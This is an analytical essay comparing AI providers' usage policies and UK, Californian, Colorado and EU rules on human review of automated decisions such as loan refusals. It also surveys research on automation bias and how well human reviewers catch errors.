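In the previous version, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the high-risk requirements to outputs that consumers see, so a bank might have argued that a recommendation read only by its own staff did not count. That argument no longer works, because the new requirement depends on what the operator does with the recommendation. Rijo (2026) also notes in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that Anthropic can now act when it suspects a violation, not only when it learns of one.

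The requirement excludes several uses, including applying a fixed rule or formula mechanically, without judging the person. For example, a model that rejects every application with a credit score below 660 would fall under this exception. The Austrian bank Erste's prototype probably would not, because Claude had to use judgment to apply the 36 written rules. However, the loans went to companies, and Anthropic's requirements are meant to protect individuals.

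Internal summaries are also exempt if they are not the final recommendation. If Claude summarises the letter from the man in the severance example for a scorecard or a busy analyst and leaves out the payment, the omission in effect determines the outcome, yet no qualified person has to check the summary.

Anthropic also waives review for some decisions that are "wholly favorable" to the individual: paying an insurance claim, approving cover for care a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. A partial approval, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions does not count as wholly favorable. The waiver resembles the German rule for insurers, and the reasoning is presumably similar, since a person who gets everything they asked for needs little protection.

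Loans are not on this list. The policy gives no reason, but a plausible one is that an approved loan is also a debt, with a rate and limit that may be worse than the applicant hoped for, whereas a paid insurance claim creates no new obligation for the customer. Insurance pricing and underwriting are also missing from the list, perhaps for the same reason.

The omission is expensive for lenders. If the invented lender used Claude to judge its 100,000 applications, a qualified person would have to review the 70,000 proposed approvals and the 30,000 refusals. At $20 per review, this would cost $2 million a year, compared with $600,000 for reviewing only the refusals. The extra $1.4 million would do little for people who were wrongly refused, although it might protect some borrowers from loans they could not afford.

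OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, are much shorter on this point. They forbid customers to automate "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The areas include credit, insurance, housing, employment and essential government services. The version in force in November 2025 referred to high-stakes "decisions". The new term also covers transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person, which makes sense now that AI agents can file forms and move money. OpenAI does not require the reviewer to have particular qualifications, nor does it say explicitly that the review must come before the action, though that is the natural reading.

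Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) requires "human supervision" when automated decisions have a "material detrimental impact" on people's rights in areas such as finance, housing, insurance and social welfare. Supervision is a weaker requirement than review, since a person who monitors the system as a whole, as under Article 14 of the AI Act, could arguably provide it. The rule also excludes most favourable decisions, because the impact must be "detrimental". The table applies the three texts to a few decisions by a language model. The entries for OpenAI and Google are interpretations, since neither company discusses these cases.

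| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a loan after weighing the file | Prior review by a qualified person | Human review | Human supervision |
| Approving a loan in full | Prior review by a qualified person | Human review | Probably nothing |
| Paying an insurance claim in full | Disclosure, but no review | Human review, if the payment is material | Probably nothing |
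| Refusing every applicant below a fixed credit score | Nothing, if the model exercises no judgment | Human review | Human supervision |

Whether the provider will make an exception matters most to operators that would rather rely on automated safeguards. Anthropic offers lenders and insurers no exceptions beyond the exemptions in its policy. It may agree to different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, so a benefits agency could conceivably negotiate an exception that a bank could not. Google may make exceptions where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm, a criterion broad enough to cover almost any use.

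OpenAI has the most relevant procedure. It can exempt a specific partner from some of its restrictions after considering who the partner is, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. The exemption applies only to that partner and that use, under any conditions OpenAI sets. A lender could in principle apply with evidence that it wrongly refuses no more people with automated safeguards than it did with human reviewers. The policy does not state what evidence would be enough, and its only example of an approved use is national security, intelligence and law enforcement.

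## Decisions that may be automated if other safeguards are in place

OpenAI's procedure lets an individual company negotiate an exemption. A legislature can similarly allow all operators to automate decisions if they provide certain safeguards. The UK has done so since February 2026, and California and Colorado will follow on 1 January 2027. In all three places, an operator that meets the conditions may let software refuse someone before any person has looked at the case.

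The most important safeguard is usually an appeal to a human. Under a law with this safeguard, people still review decisions, but only when someone objects. Removing human review altogether is a bigger step, because a refused applicant then cannot reach anyone with the power to change the outcome. All three laws mostly replace human review before a decision with appeals, though each has a gap that might let an operator avoid human review entirely.

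### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK's post-Brexit version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Most operators no longer need to rely on a contract, legal authorisation or consent to automate a significant decision. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

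In return, Article 22C requires operators to give people information about the decision, let them make representations, have a human intervene if they ask, and let them contest the outcome. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, are still subject to stricter conditions and need either explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or a law.

An online lender gains little from the new articles, because the contract exception already let it make automated decisions and review them on request. The articles matter more to operators that have no contract with the person. SCHUFA, for example, scored people who were applying to a bank. If a British court followed the SCHUFA judgment and treated a score as a decision, a UK credit bureau could keep scoring people without relying on an exception, provided it offered the safeguards.

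The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, published *What are the ADM safeguards?* as draft guidance in March 2026. The guidance distinguishes human involvement, which happens while the decision is being made, from human intervention, which happens afterwards at the person's request. These articles don't apply to a decision with meaningful human involvement. For an intervention to count, the reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome, suitable training and access to the original data, and should consider any new evidence. The operator has one month to respond, or three if the case is complex.

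The guidance also does not count spot checks as human intervention, because the person affected does not initiate them. An operator therefore cannot answer an applicant's request for human intervention by showing that a recent sample of its refusals contained hardly any errors.

An appeal may work better than prior review for people who were refused because a fact was missing. The lender would have to give the man with the severance payment an explanation of his refusal. For a loan, the ICO suggests this might include the data used, the period it covered and the risk factors the system identified. He could then see that the lender had recorded no income and send the letter about his severance payment. An employee reviewing the refusal beforehand would have had only the form, which listed his income as zero. But prior review also covers people who would never have objected.

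The UK government can change some of these terms by regulation, with Parliament's approval. Ministers may add safeguards or declare that certain measures are not good enough. They may not amend Article 22C, so they cannot use this power to replace human intervention with an automated check. But Article 22D also lets them specify cases that count as having meaningful human involvement. Suppose they specified lending decisions in which an employee glances at the system's red light before sending the refusal. Those decisions would no longer count as automated, and applicants would lose the right to an appeal under Article 22C even though nobody had properly considered their cases.

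Under the same act, human review can also replace the usual safeguards. The police may withhold those safeguards if telling a suspect about an automated decision would obstruct an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as is reasonably practicable. The suspect loses the chance to object but gets a human review without asking. The rule for the intelligence services is looser. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so an unused opportunity would apparently be enough to keep a decision out of that category.

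### California's choice between opting out and appealing

California's privacy regulator issued the state's rules, which also cover cybersecurity audits and risk assessments (*Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*). They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares them with Colorado's law in *A view from DC*. The California rules cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but not insurance or public benefits. They also cover only decisions to provide or deny a service, so they generally don't apply when someone is offered a worse price.

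A business can avoid the rules by keeping a person properly involved in each decision. That person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This is close to what meaningful review means elsewhere.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules apply regardless of the type of software. The agency deleted references to artificial intelligence from its draft, and when a commenter worried that companies would exploit the change, it replied that the rules apply to any technology that replaces human decision-making. They could therefore cover a fixed minimum credit score as well as a language model.

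A business that automates a significant decision must give people notice before using the system, and must explain how the system processed their information and what it produced if they ask. It must also either let people opt out and use another process to decide about them, or let them appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

Most businesses will probably choose appeals over opt-outs because appeals are cheaper. Suppose a random 10% of the invented lender's 100,000 applicants opt out. Employees must then decide 10,000 cases, which costs $200,000 even at $20 each. The software would have wrongly refused 150 of these people. If the employees avoid 40% of those errors, as the earlier reviewers did, 60 people benefit. At the rates assumed earlier, appeals cost $34,500 and help 240 people.

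The appeal does better in this example because people use it once they know they have been refused. But real applicants would not opt out at random. Someone who reads the notice and knows that his income looks strange on a form has a good reason to ask for a human reviewer at the start. An opt-out would also spare him the refusal, which matters if he needs the money by a certain date. The rules let the business choose which of the two to offer, and the applicant has no say.

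California requires neither an opt-out nor an appeal for some decisions. One exception covers systems that a business uses solely to assess someone's ability to perform, for a hiring or admission decision, provided the system works for that purpose and does not discriminate unlawfully. Evidence that the system meets these conditions takes the place of human review. A rejected candidate can still ask what the system produced, but nobody has to reconsider the result, even if the system misread the candidate's answers.

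### Colorado and commercial reasonableness

Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. The older law would have required developers and operators of high-risk AI to take reasonable care, according to the law firm blog Byte Back (2026). The new law focuses on telling people about decisions and letting them respond.

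The law applies more widely than the British and Californian rules, because a decision can be covered even when a person makes it. The software's output only has to "materially influence" the decision, meaning that it affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. The law covers insurance and public benefits as well as the fields that California covers, although many insurers and healthcare organizations are exempt because other laws regulate them. Adverse outcomes also include prices or terms so much worse that they restrict someone's access to a service.

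The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* lets operators use software in decisions about individuals without providing prior review or an opt-out. They must announce that they use it and, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, describe the decision and the software's role in it. The person can then ask to see and correct the data, though not to correct a score or prediction, and is entitled to meaningful human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to Holland & Knight's (2026) summary of the definition, the reviewer must have authority and training, consider primary evidence, understand the system's limitations and not default to its output.

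That phrase could allow an operator to remove people altogether, depending on how it is interpreted. In August, the Colorado Attorney General (2026) published draft rules that list seven factors for interpreting it, including the size of the harm, whether the harm is reversible, the value of looking at the evidence, the operator's size and the cost of the review. The operator would have to prove with specific evidence that a review is unreasonable. If the harm is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing, review is presumed reasonable unless it is technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome.

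Several of these factors correspond to terms in the cost test that American courts apply to government procedure. For the invented lender, prior review cost $1,000 for each wrongful refusal it corrected. Appeals at $20 each cost only about $144 per correction, because the people who object are more likely to have been wrongly refused. Most wrongful refusals of a loan probably do more than $144 of harm, so this lender would find it hard to argue that appeals are unreasonable. If each appeal cost $350, each correction would cost about $2,500, and the lender would have a much stronger argument against appeals for small loans. These figures leave out the 285 loans that reviewers grant by mistake, which the lender could count as a further cost.

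The draft also allows a review to consist of checking the software. In one example, a shopper applies for a store's credit card at the checkout and the system rejects the application. The reviewer only has to confirm that the system worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was below the card's threshold, without looking at the evidence behind the score. In another example, software predicts that a tenant will not pay the rent, using a record of lease violations that omits the fact that the tenant was cleared of some of them. Checking the software would not supply the missing fact, so the reviewer must consider the tenant's evidence.

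The type of review therefore depends partly on what the person writes in the request. The man with the severance payment would be in a similar position to the tenant if he explained where his income came from. If he wrote only that the refusal was unfair, a reviewer might confirm that the scorecard had worked as designed and uphold the refusal.

Under the August draft, the kind of software the law regulates may not assist in the review, so an operator could not count a second language model's recheck of the refusal as meaningful human review. The bill as introduced excluded tools that only summarise or organise information for a person, so a reviewer might still be able to use a model to summarise a long file. As with Anthropic's similar exemption, the summary could leave out a fact that matters to the decision.

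The attorney general issued a revised draft on 6 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the draft's requirements for human review are still stricter than the law's. Crenshaw also objects to the presumption that software influenced a decision whenever the decision-maker saw its output and reached a consistent result, arguing that this penalises accurate systems and makes human review less worthwhile. The objection has some merit, but an operator can rebut the presumption by showing that the employee independently reviewed substantial information. It seems reasonable to put this burden on the operator, who, unlike the applicant, has the relevant records.

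Applicants can do little to enforce these duties themselves, because only the attorney general can enforce them and the law creates no new right to sue. Until 2030, an operator that breaks the law will usually get 60 days to fix the violation before enforcement, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature expected the law to require an additional 0.4 of a full-time post and provided $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year. The attorney general has said that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while operators adapt. In most cases, therefore, the operator will probably make the final decision on whether a review is commercially reasonable.

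A lawsuit that Elon Musk's AI company xAI filed in April 2026 over the 2024 law has caused some confusion about when the new law starts. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, describes enforcement as suspended. However, *Colorado Legislature Passes Major Rewrite of Landmark AI Act, Shifting Compliance Focus* reports that the attorney general agreed to pause enforcement of the 2024 law, and that the effect on its replacement was unclear. Neither report shows that a court has blocked the new law. Zweifel-Keegan, writing on 20 November, still gave 1 January 2027 as the compliance date. Byte Back notes that the law's main duties will apply from then even if the detailed rules are unfinished, so an operator that waits for the lawsuit to be resolved is taking a risk.

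### The EU's proposal to loosen Article 22

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to relax Article 22, which would have brought the EU closer to the British approach. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the change would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The national governments negotiating in the Council of the EU appear to have dropped the idea quickly. Cyprus, which held the Council's presidency, circulated a *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) on 20 February. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the changes to the structure of Article 22 seemed to be gone, along with several other changes to the GDPR. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that Cyprus presented another draft on 27 May.

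By 11 June the file was on its way to the European Parliament, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Parliament could still try to restore the Commission's version, but it has to agree on a final text with the Council. The existing Article 22 applies until then, and operators in the EU should not plan on the looser rule.

### Replacing the reviewer

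Brazil's Bill 2338, as introduced in 2023, would have given people a right to request human review of decisions that significantly affected them, but it excused operators who could prove that review was impossible. Those operators had to use effective alternative measures to re-examine the decision in light of the person's arguments and to repair any harm. A language model might conceivably do the re-examination. But a lender would not have qualified for the exception merely because reviewers were expensive. The Senate amended the bill before passing it in December 2024, so a final law may well differ.

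A pilot in Utah reduces human review in stages. Since 5 October 2026, the state has let an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, the physician reviews decisions after the system has made them, and after that checks a weekly sample.

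Unlike the British, Californian and Colorado laws, this arrangement gives the company evidence of how often the system makes mistakes before most of the protection ends. The evidence comes from the corrections the physician makes while still checking every case. A lender could do the same by having analysts review its first few thousand refusals. The short list of treatments also limits the damage a mistake can do, even if the physician misses it.

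However, the reported stages depend on the number of patients, not on how many errors the physician finds. A hundred patients may also be too few to reveal rare errors. If the system made a serious error with one patient in 200, there would be about a 60% chance that none occurred among the first 100. One would probably occur by the 500th patient, but by then the physician is checking decisions only after the fact. In the last stage, most patients have no physician looking at their case unless they complain or are in the sample.

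None of these rules requires an operator to show that its safeguards protect people as well as prior human review would. Under the UK's Articles 22A to 22D, an operator does not have to show that an appeal prevents as many wrongful refusals as prior review would. In Colorado, an operator can avoid a review by showing that it would cost too much, without showing that anything else protects the applicant. California's exception for hiring and admissions comes closest to such a requirement because it depends on whether the system works. But a system could work reasonably well and still reject a larger number of qualified candidates than a recruiter would.

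The table compares the four arrangements that apply now or will apply from January 2027. In the first three rows, the operator is the first to judge its own safeguards, and a regulator may become involved only after a complaint.

| Arrangement | Trigger | When a person reviews | Permitted substitute | Who judges adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Afterwards, on request | A human appeal instead of prior review, but nothing instead of the appeal | The operator, then the ICO or a court |
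| California | A significant decision that a covered business makes without human involvement | On appeal, unless the business offers an opt-out | A human appeal instead of an opt-out; for some hiring and admissions systems, proof that the system works and does not discriminate unlawfully | The business, then state regulators |
| Colorado | An adverse outcome that software materially influenced | Afterwards, on request | No review if it would be commercially unreasonable; under the August draft, sometimes a check of the software | The operator, then the attorney general |
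| Utah's acne pilot | A new prescription issued by the AI system | Beforehand for 100 patients, afterwards up to the 500th, then a weekly sample | Later checks and samples instead of prior approval | The state, which approved the pilot |

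## How well human review works in practice

The rules described so far assume that a human reviewer will catch mistakes. Privacy regulators no longer take this for granted, and since 2025 several have published detailed advice on how to stop review from becoming a formality. Researchers have found that many people handle automated recommendations badly, but the results vary a lot with the task and what the reviewer knows.

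### What regulators expect of a reviewer

European regulators broadly agree that a reviewer needs authority, competence, information, time and independence.

Reviewers need more than formal permission to override a system. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) is a consultation draft; the final guidance followed that July. The draft describes a manager who gets an alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but has never learned how to correct the system. Staff may also be afraid to use their authority. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result but rarely did. The system recorded every correction, and one adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to make any "because the Ministry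 will check it".

Competent reviewers understand both the field and the system's weaknesses. The Dutch Data Protection Authority points out that judging an algorithm's output can be harder than making the decision without it. It suggests pairing a specialist in the decision with a specialist in the algorithm when nobody has both kinds of knowledge. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which it wrote for EU institutions in May 2026, recommends that staff periodically decide cases without the system. This would show whether their skills have faded.

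Reviewers also need information that the system lacks or cannot interpret. A reviewer may recognise a misplaced comma in an amount that an algorithm treats as a sign of fraud, or know that an address field is empty because the address is confidential. The Dutch authority adds that the reviewer sometimes has to contact the person concerned, as the case of the man with the severance payment would require.

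Independent reviewers can decide against the operator's interests. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, calls for reviewers who can influence senior managers, and for a log of every override and the reasons for it. The Dutch authority gives the opposite example of an insurance intermediary that tells its reviewers not to side with customers too often. Such reviewers could fail to protect customers even with enough time and training.

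These conditions have to be met in every case. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the ICO's draft guidance requires a person to consider each decision before it takes effect, so checking a sample is not enough. Chambers reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many probably failed this test without realising it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes recruitment software that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is supposed to review them all, but studies the green ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button to reject each candidate.

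Thirty employers are too few to show how common this habit is. But it is easy to understand, and the red light in German lending could encourage it too.

### Twelve minutes or one

An operator can cut the time for each review without changing any written policy. If the invented lender's reviewers spend 12 minutes on each of the 30,000 proposed refusals, they need 6,000 hours a year, or about four full-time jobs at 1,500 hours of reviewing each. At one minute per file, they need 500 hours, a third of one job, and the lender can still truthfully claim that a person looks at every refusal. If the $20 review assumed earlier takes 12 minutes and costs are proportional to time, the shorter review cuts the annual bill from $600,000 to $50,000.

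A reviewer can read the score and the main reason for the refusal in one minute, but comparing the declared income with bank statements or calling the applicant takes longer. The Dutch authority sets no minimum time because decisions differ too much, but it asks operators how many cases each reviewer handles per day and whether reviewers have targets. The EDPS recommends limiting reviewers' workload per shift and giving them no other tasks during review.

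Targets can lead staff to skip proper review even when they know how to do it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices. Staff were responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many let them through without proper review, partly because managers set targets for the number of notices.

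Even generous time limits do not keep people attentive. Each of the lender's four reviewers would read 7,500 files a year, or about 34 per working day. If 5% of the refusals are wrongful, a reviewer sees fewer than two wrongful refusals a day. If the lender improves its system and only 1% are wrongful, a reviewer sees one roughly every three days. The EDPS warns that vigilance declines when errors are rare, so reviewers may become less careful as the system improves.

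### What an override rate can show

The obvious way to monitor reviewers is to count how often they override the system. External auditors did this for Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, and found that police officers followed its recommendations 95% of the time. The European Data Protection Supervisor says this raises questions about how independent the officers' judgment was.

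A low override rate is hard to interpret on its own, because it can mean that the system is accurate or that the reviewers are passive. The hypothetical lender's reviewers correct 600 of 30,000 proposed refusals, so they agree with the system 98% of the time. Reviewers who corrected all 1,500 of the system's errors and made none of their own would still agree with it 95% of the time.

An operator can tell the two apart by planting errors. Airports similarly insert fake weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately tell screeners whether they caught the threat. A lender could take applications that a careful panel has approved, attach a false refusal to each, and mix them in with the real files. It would have to remove the false refusals before sending any notices.

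The table compares two hypothetical lenders with the same override rate. For simplicity, their reviewers never reverse a correct refusal.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals among 30,000 proposals | 400 | 1,500 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 75% | 20% |
| Overrides | 300 | 300 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Applicants still wrongly refused | 100 | 1,200 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 200 | About 150 | About 40 |

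Each lender can also use the planted errors to estimate how many real errors it has, by dividing the number of correct overrides by the catch rate. For lender B, the estimate is 300 / 0.2, or 1,500. With only 200 planted files, this estimate is rough, and the true number could plausibly be between about 1,150 and 2,000.

The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones. If the lender plants obvious typing mistakes, reviewers will catch nearly all of them, and the lender will conclude that few real errors remain. Errors that come from missing facts are especially hard to plant, because the file contains no sign of them. The lender would need someone to pose as the applicant and answer when reviewers call. Planted errors also don't measure how often reviewers reverse correct refusals, so someone has to decide a sample of the reversed cases again.

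Both the Dutch authority and the ICO suggest such exercises, which they call mystery shopping. The Dutch authority also warns that reviewers who feel watched may become less willing to challenge the algorithm. Operators can reduce this risk by using the results for training rather than punishment.

### What researchers found before 2025

Green's 2022 article on human oversight, cited earlier, compares government policies with evidence on whether people can carry them out. Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without precisely defining the word. Green concludes that, according to the vast majority of research, people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies rely on.

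Much of that research concerns automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, which found that people doing flight tasks cross-checked less when they had an automated aid. Later researchers found similar behaviour in many kinds of work. London police officers who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they were. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, where intervening would have helped most.

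Training and explanations are the usual remedies for automation bias, but training only reduces it, and explanations can make it worse. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, some with a recommendation from software. When the recommendation was wrong and came with an easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose significantly worse treatments.

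The broadest measurement comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as in prior review.

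People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). For tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, such as loan decisions, the shortfall was 0.27 standard deviations.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that whether adding a person improved on the AI alone depended on which performed better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

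In one set of experiments, people working with an AI were less accurate than the AI alone on one task and more accurate on another. The participants were comparable across the tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time on both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

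AI has improved greatly since 2023, so there are probably now more tasks in which a reviewer who sees only what the AI sees will make the results worse. The averages are a weaker guide to reviewers who can get more information. Someone labelling a picture of a bird has no one to ask, whereas a loan reviewer can ask the applicant where the money came from. Results also varied enormously between experiments, and the task and the relative skill of the human and the AI explained only part of the variation.

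### Overrides by screeners, judges and officials

The most encouraging evidence comes from real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20 based on official records. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. The county later discovered that a fault had made some database queries return zeros, so some scores were wrong.

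*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined decisions by child welfare hotline workers whose risk-scoring tool sometimes showed them incorrect scores. It compared recalculated scores with the scores the workers saw and the decisions they made. The workers' decisions had changed after the tool was introduced, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

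This natural experiment cannot show that every departure was good for the child, because most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones and a recalculated score is still only a prediction. It does show that people can notice a faulty input under the right conditions. The workers had heard the call and could look up the underlying records, whereas a reviewer who sees only a loan form has nothing to check a misleading zero against.

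*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of US bail decisions by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that first circulated in 2022, found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. These results correct for selective labels, the problem that misconduct before trial can be observed only for defendants who are released.

The better judges seem to have used information that the algorithm did not have. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that a model with this information was better at predicting the decisions of the judges who outperformed the algorithm, and worse at predicting those of the other judges. An average across all judges would hide this difference, so an employer that wanted to use it to choose reviewers would need to measure each person's overrides separately and have enough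 of them to rule out luck.

Other judges' overrides varied with the defendant's personal characteristics. According to the same review, Stevenson and Doleac found that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would depart from an algorithm's sentencing advice, and Black defendants received longer sentences. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of pretrial detention in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. An operator that only counted overrides might have concluded that these judges were reviewing cases conscientiously.

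People can also introduce bias by following advice selectively. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first two, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert giving the same advice. But in the second, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being decided on, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence.

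Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find selective adherence among the 1,345 civil servants in their third experiment, so their evidence for it comes from ordinary participants. The experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to police childcare benefits, and the researchers suspect that officials were unusually alert to discrimination at the time. It is uncertain whether officials behave the same way when there has been no recent scandal.

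### Studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have not overturned these findings. In an experiment for the European Commission (EU Policy Lab, 2025), 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions, some of them with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as one designed to be fair. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not eliminate it, because their own biases still had an effect.

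Follow-up interviews suggested that one reason was that participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had told them to. This supports the regulators' emphasis on independence, especially since the participants were the kind of people who would review loans. The study also suggests that improving the software reduced discrimination more than having a professional check it.

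*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (July 2026) deals with a task similar to checking refusals. A court can issue a default judgment when someone sued over a debt does not respond, but a reviewer should still check that the creditor owns the debt, has the right address and has not sued too late. For cases in which the AI gave a wrong recommendation, the paper compares reviewers who saw the recommendation with reviewers who worked alone. Those who saw it generally got fewer of these cases right, but the differences were small.

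The small differences are more encouraging than one might expect from the older experiments. The task may partly explain them, since each requirement is a specific question that a reviewer can answer by looking at a document. Operators now give language models similar work. In a prototype from the Austrian bank Erste, for example, a reviewer can check the model's answer to each written rule.

If a language model instead writes a fluent paragraph on why an applicant is a poor risk, its output is probably harder to review. The paragraph resembles the simple explanations that misled the clinicians in 2021, and it may omit the fact that would have changed the outcome. The draft rulings in Nevada's plan for unemployment benefits could raise the same problem. Planted errors would be especially useful here, because an operator can have the model write a convincing justification for a decision the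 operator knows is wrong.

### When reviewers help and when they do harm

Reviewers are most useful when they have information the system lacks, as the call workers did. They can also correct visible errors, such as an income with an extra zero, and make exceptions in cases the system's designers did not foresee, such as the German home loan for parents on leave. In all three situations, the reviewer does not have to predict repayment better than the software.

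Human reviewers are least useful when they second-guess a prediction using the same data as the system. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnostic tasks, in which there is a fact to find, from prognostic tasks, which concern an uncertain future. Researchers have mostly observed automation bias in diagnostic tasks. In prognostic tasks they have more often seen the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a system's advice after seeing it make mistakes. In lending, a reviewer would ideally question the facts in the file and leave the forecast alone, but may be inclined to do the opposite.

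Fatigue and deference make reviewers miss errors, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance. Fear of blame can have the same effect. Research suggests that people rely less blindly on automation when they have to account for their decisions, but in Poland advisers faced scrutiny only when they corrected a result, and had nothing to explain if they left a wrong one in place. An operator that asks reviewers to justify overrides should therefore also ask them to justify a sample of the refusals they confirm.

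Reviewers cannot find an error that leaves no trace in the file. Suppose that 900 of the invented lender's 1,500 wrongful refusals are due to missing facts, such as the severance payment. Reviewers who only read files can then correct at most 600, which is the 40% assumed earlier, so doubling their time would not help any more applicants. To help the other 900, the lender has to contact people before refusing them or make it easy for them to appeal.

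### Whether review makes flawed systems acceptable

Green also argues that human oversight can do harm by making flawed systems seem acceptable. The main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing. The court doubted the score's accuracy and fairness but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. As Green points out, there is no reason to use a score unless it can change the outcome, in which case its flaws matter.

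The court in this example accepted a questionable tool because a person remained in charge, but one example does not establish how often this happens or whether agencies would have rejected such tools without the promise of oversight. Allegheny County also defended its tool by pointing to its workers' discretion. Research there found that the workers departed from faulty scores, which gives that defence some support.

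The ICO's findings on recruitment are better evidence for Green's claim. Employers believed that a manager's involvement meant their decisions were not automated, so they had no reason to offer the safeguards that UK law requires for automated decisions. A rejected candidate could therefore get neither a proper review nor the appeal that a lawful automated process would have offered, and would then be worse off with nominal human review than with none.

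One objection to Green is that the results of badly designed review are weak evidence of what good review could achieve. Green accepts that some improvement is likely and mentions several promising methods. One is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, which has improved results in experiments. The EDPS recommends training reviewers on real examples of system failures, citing research that this reduces automation bias.

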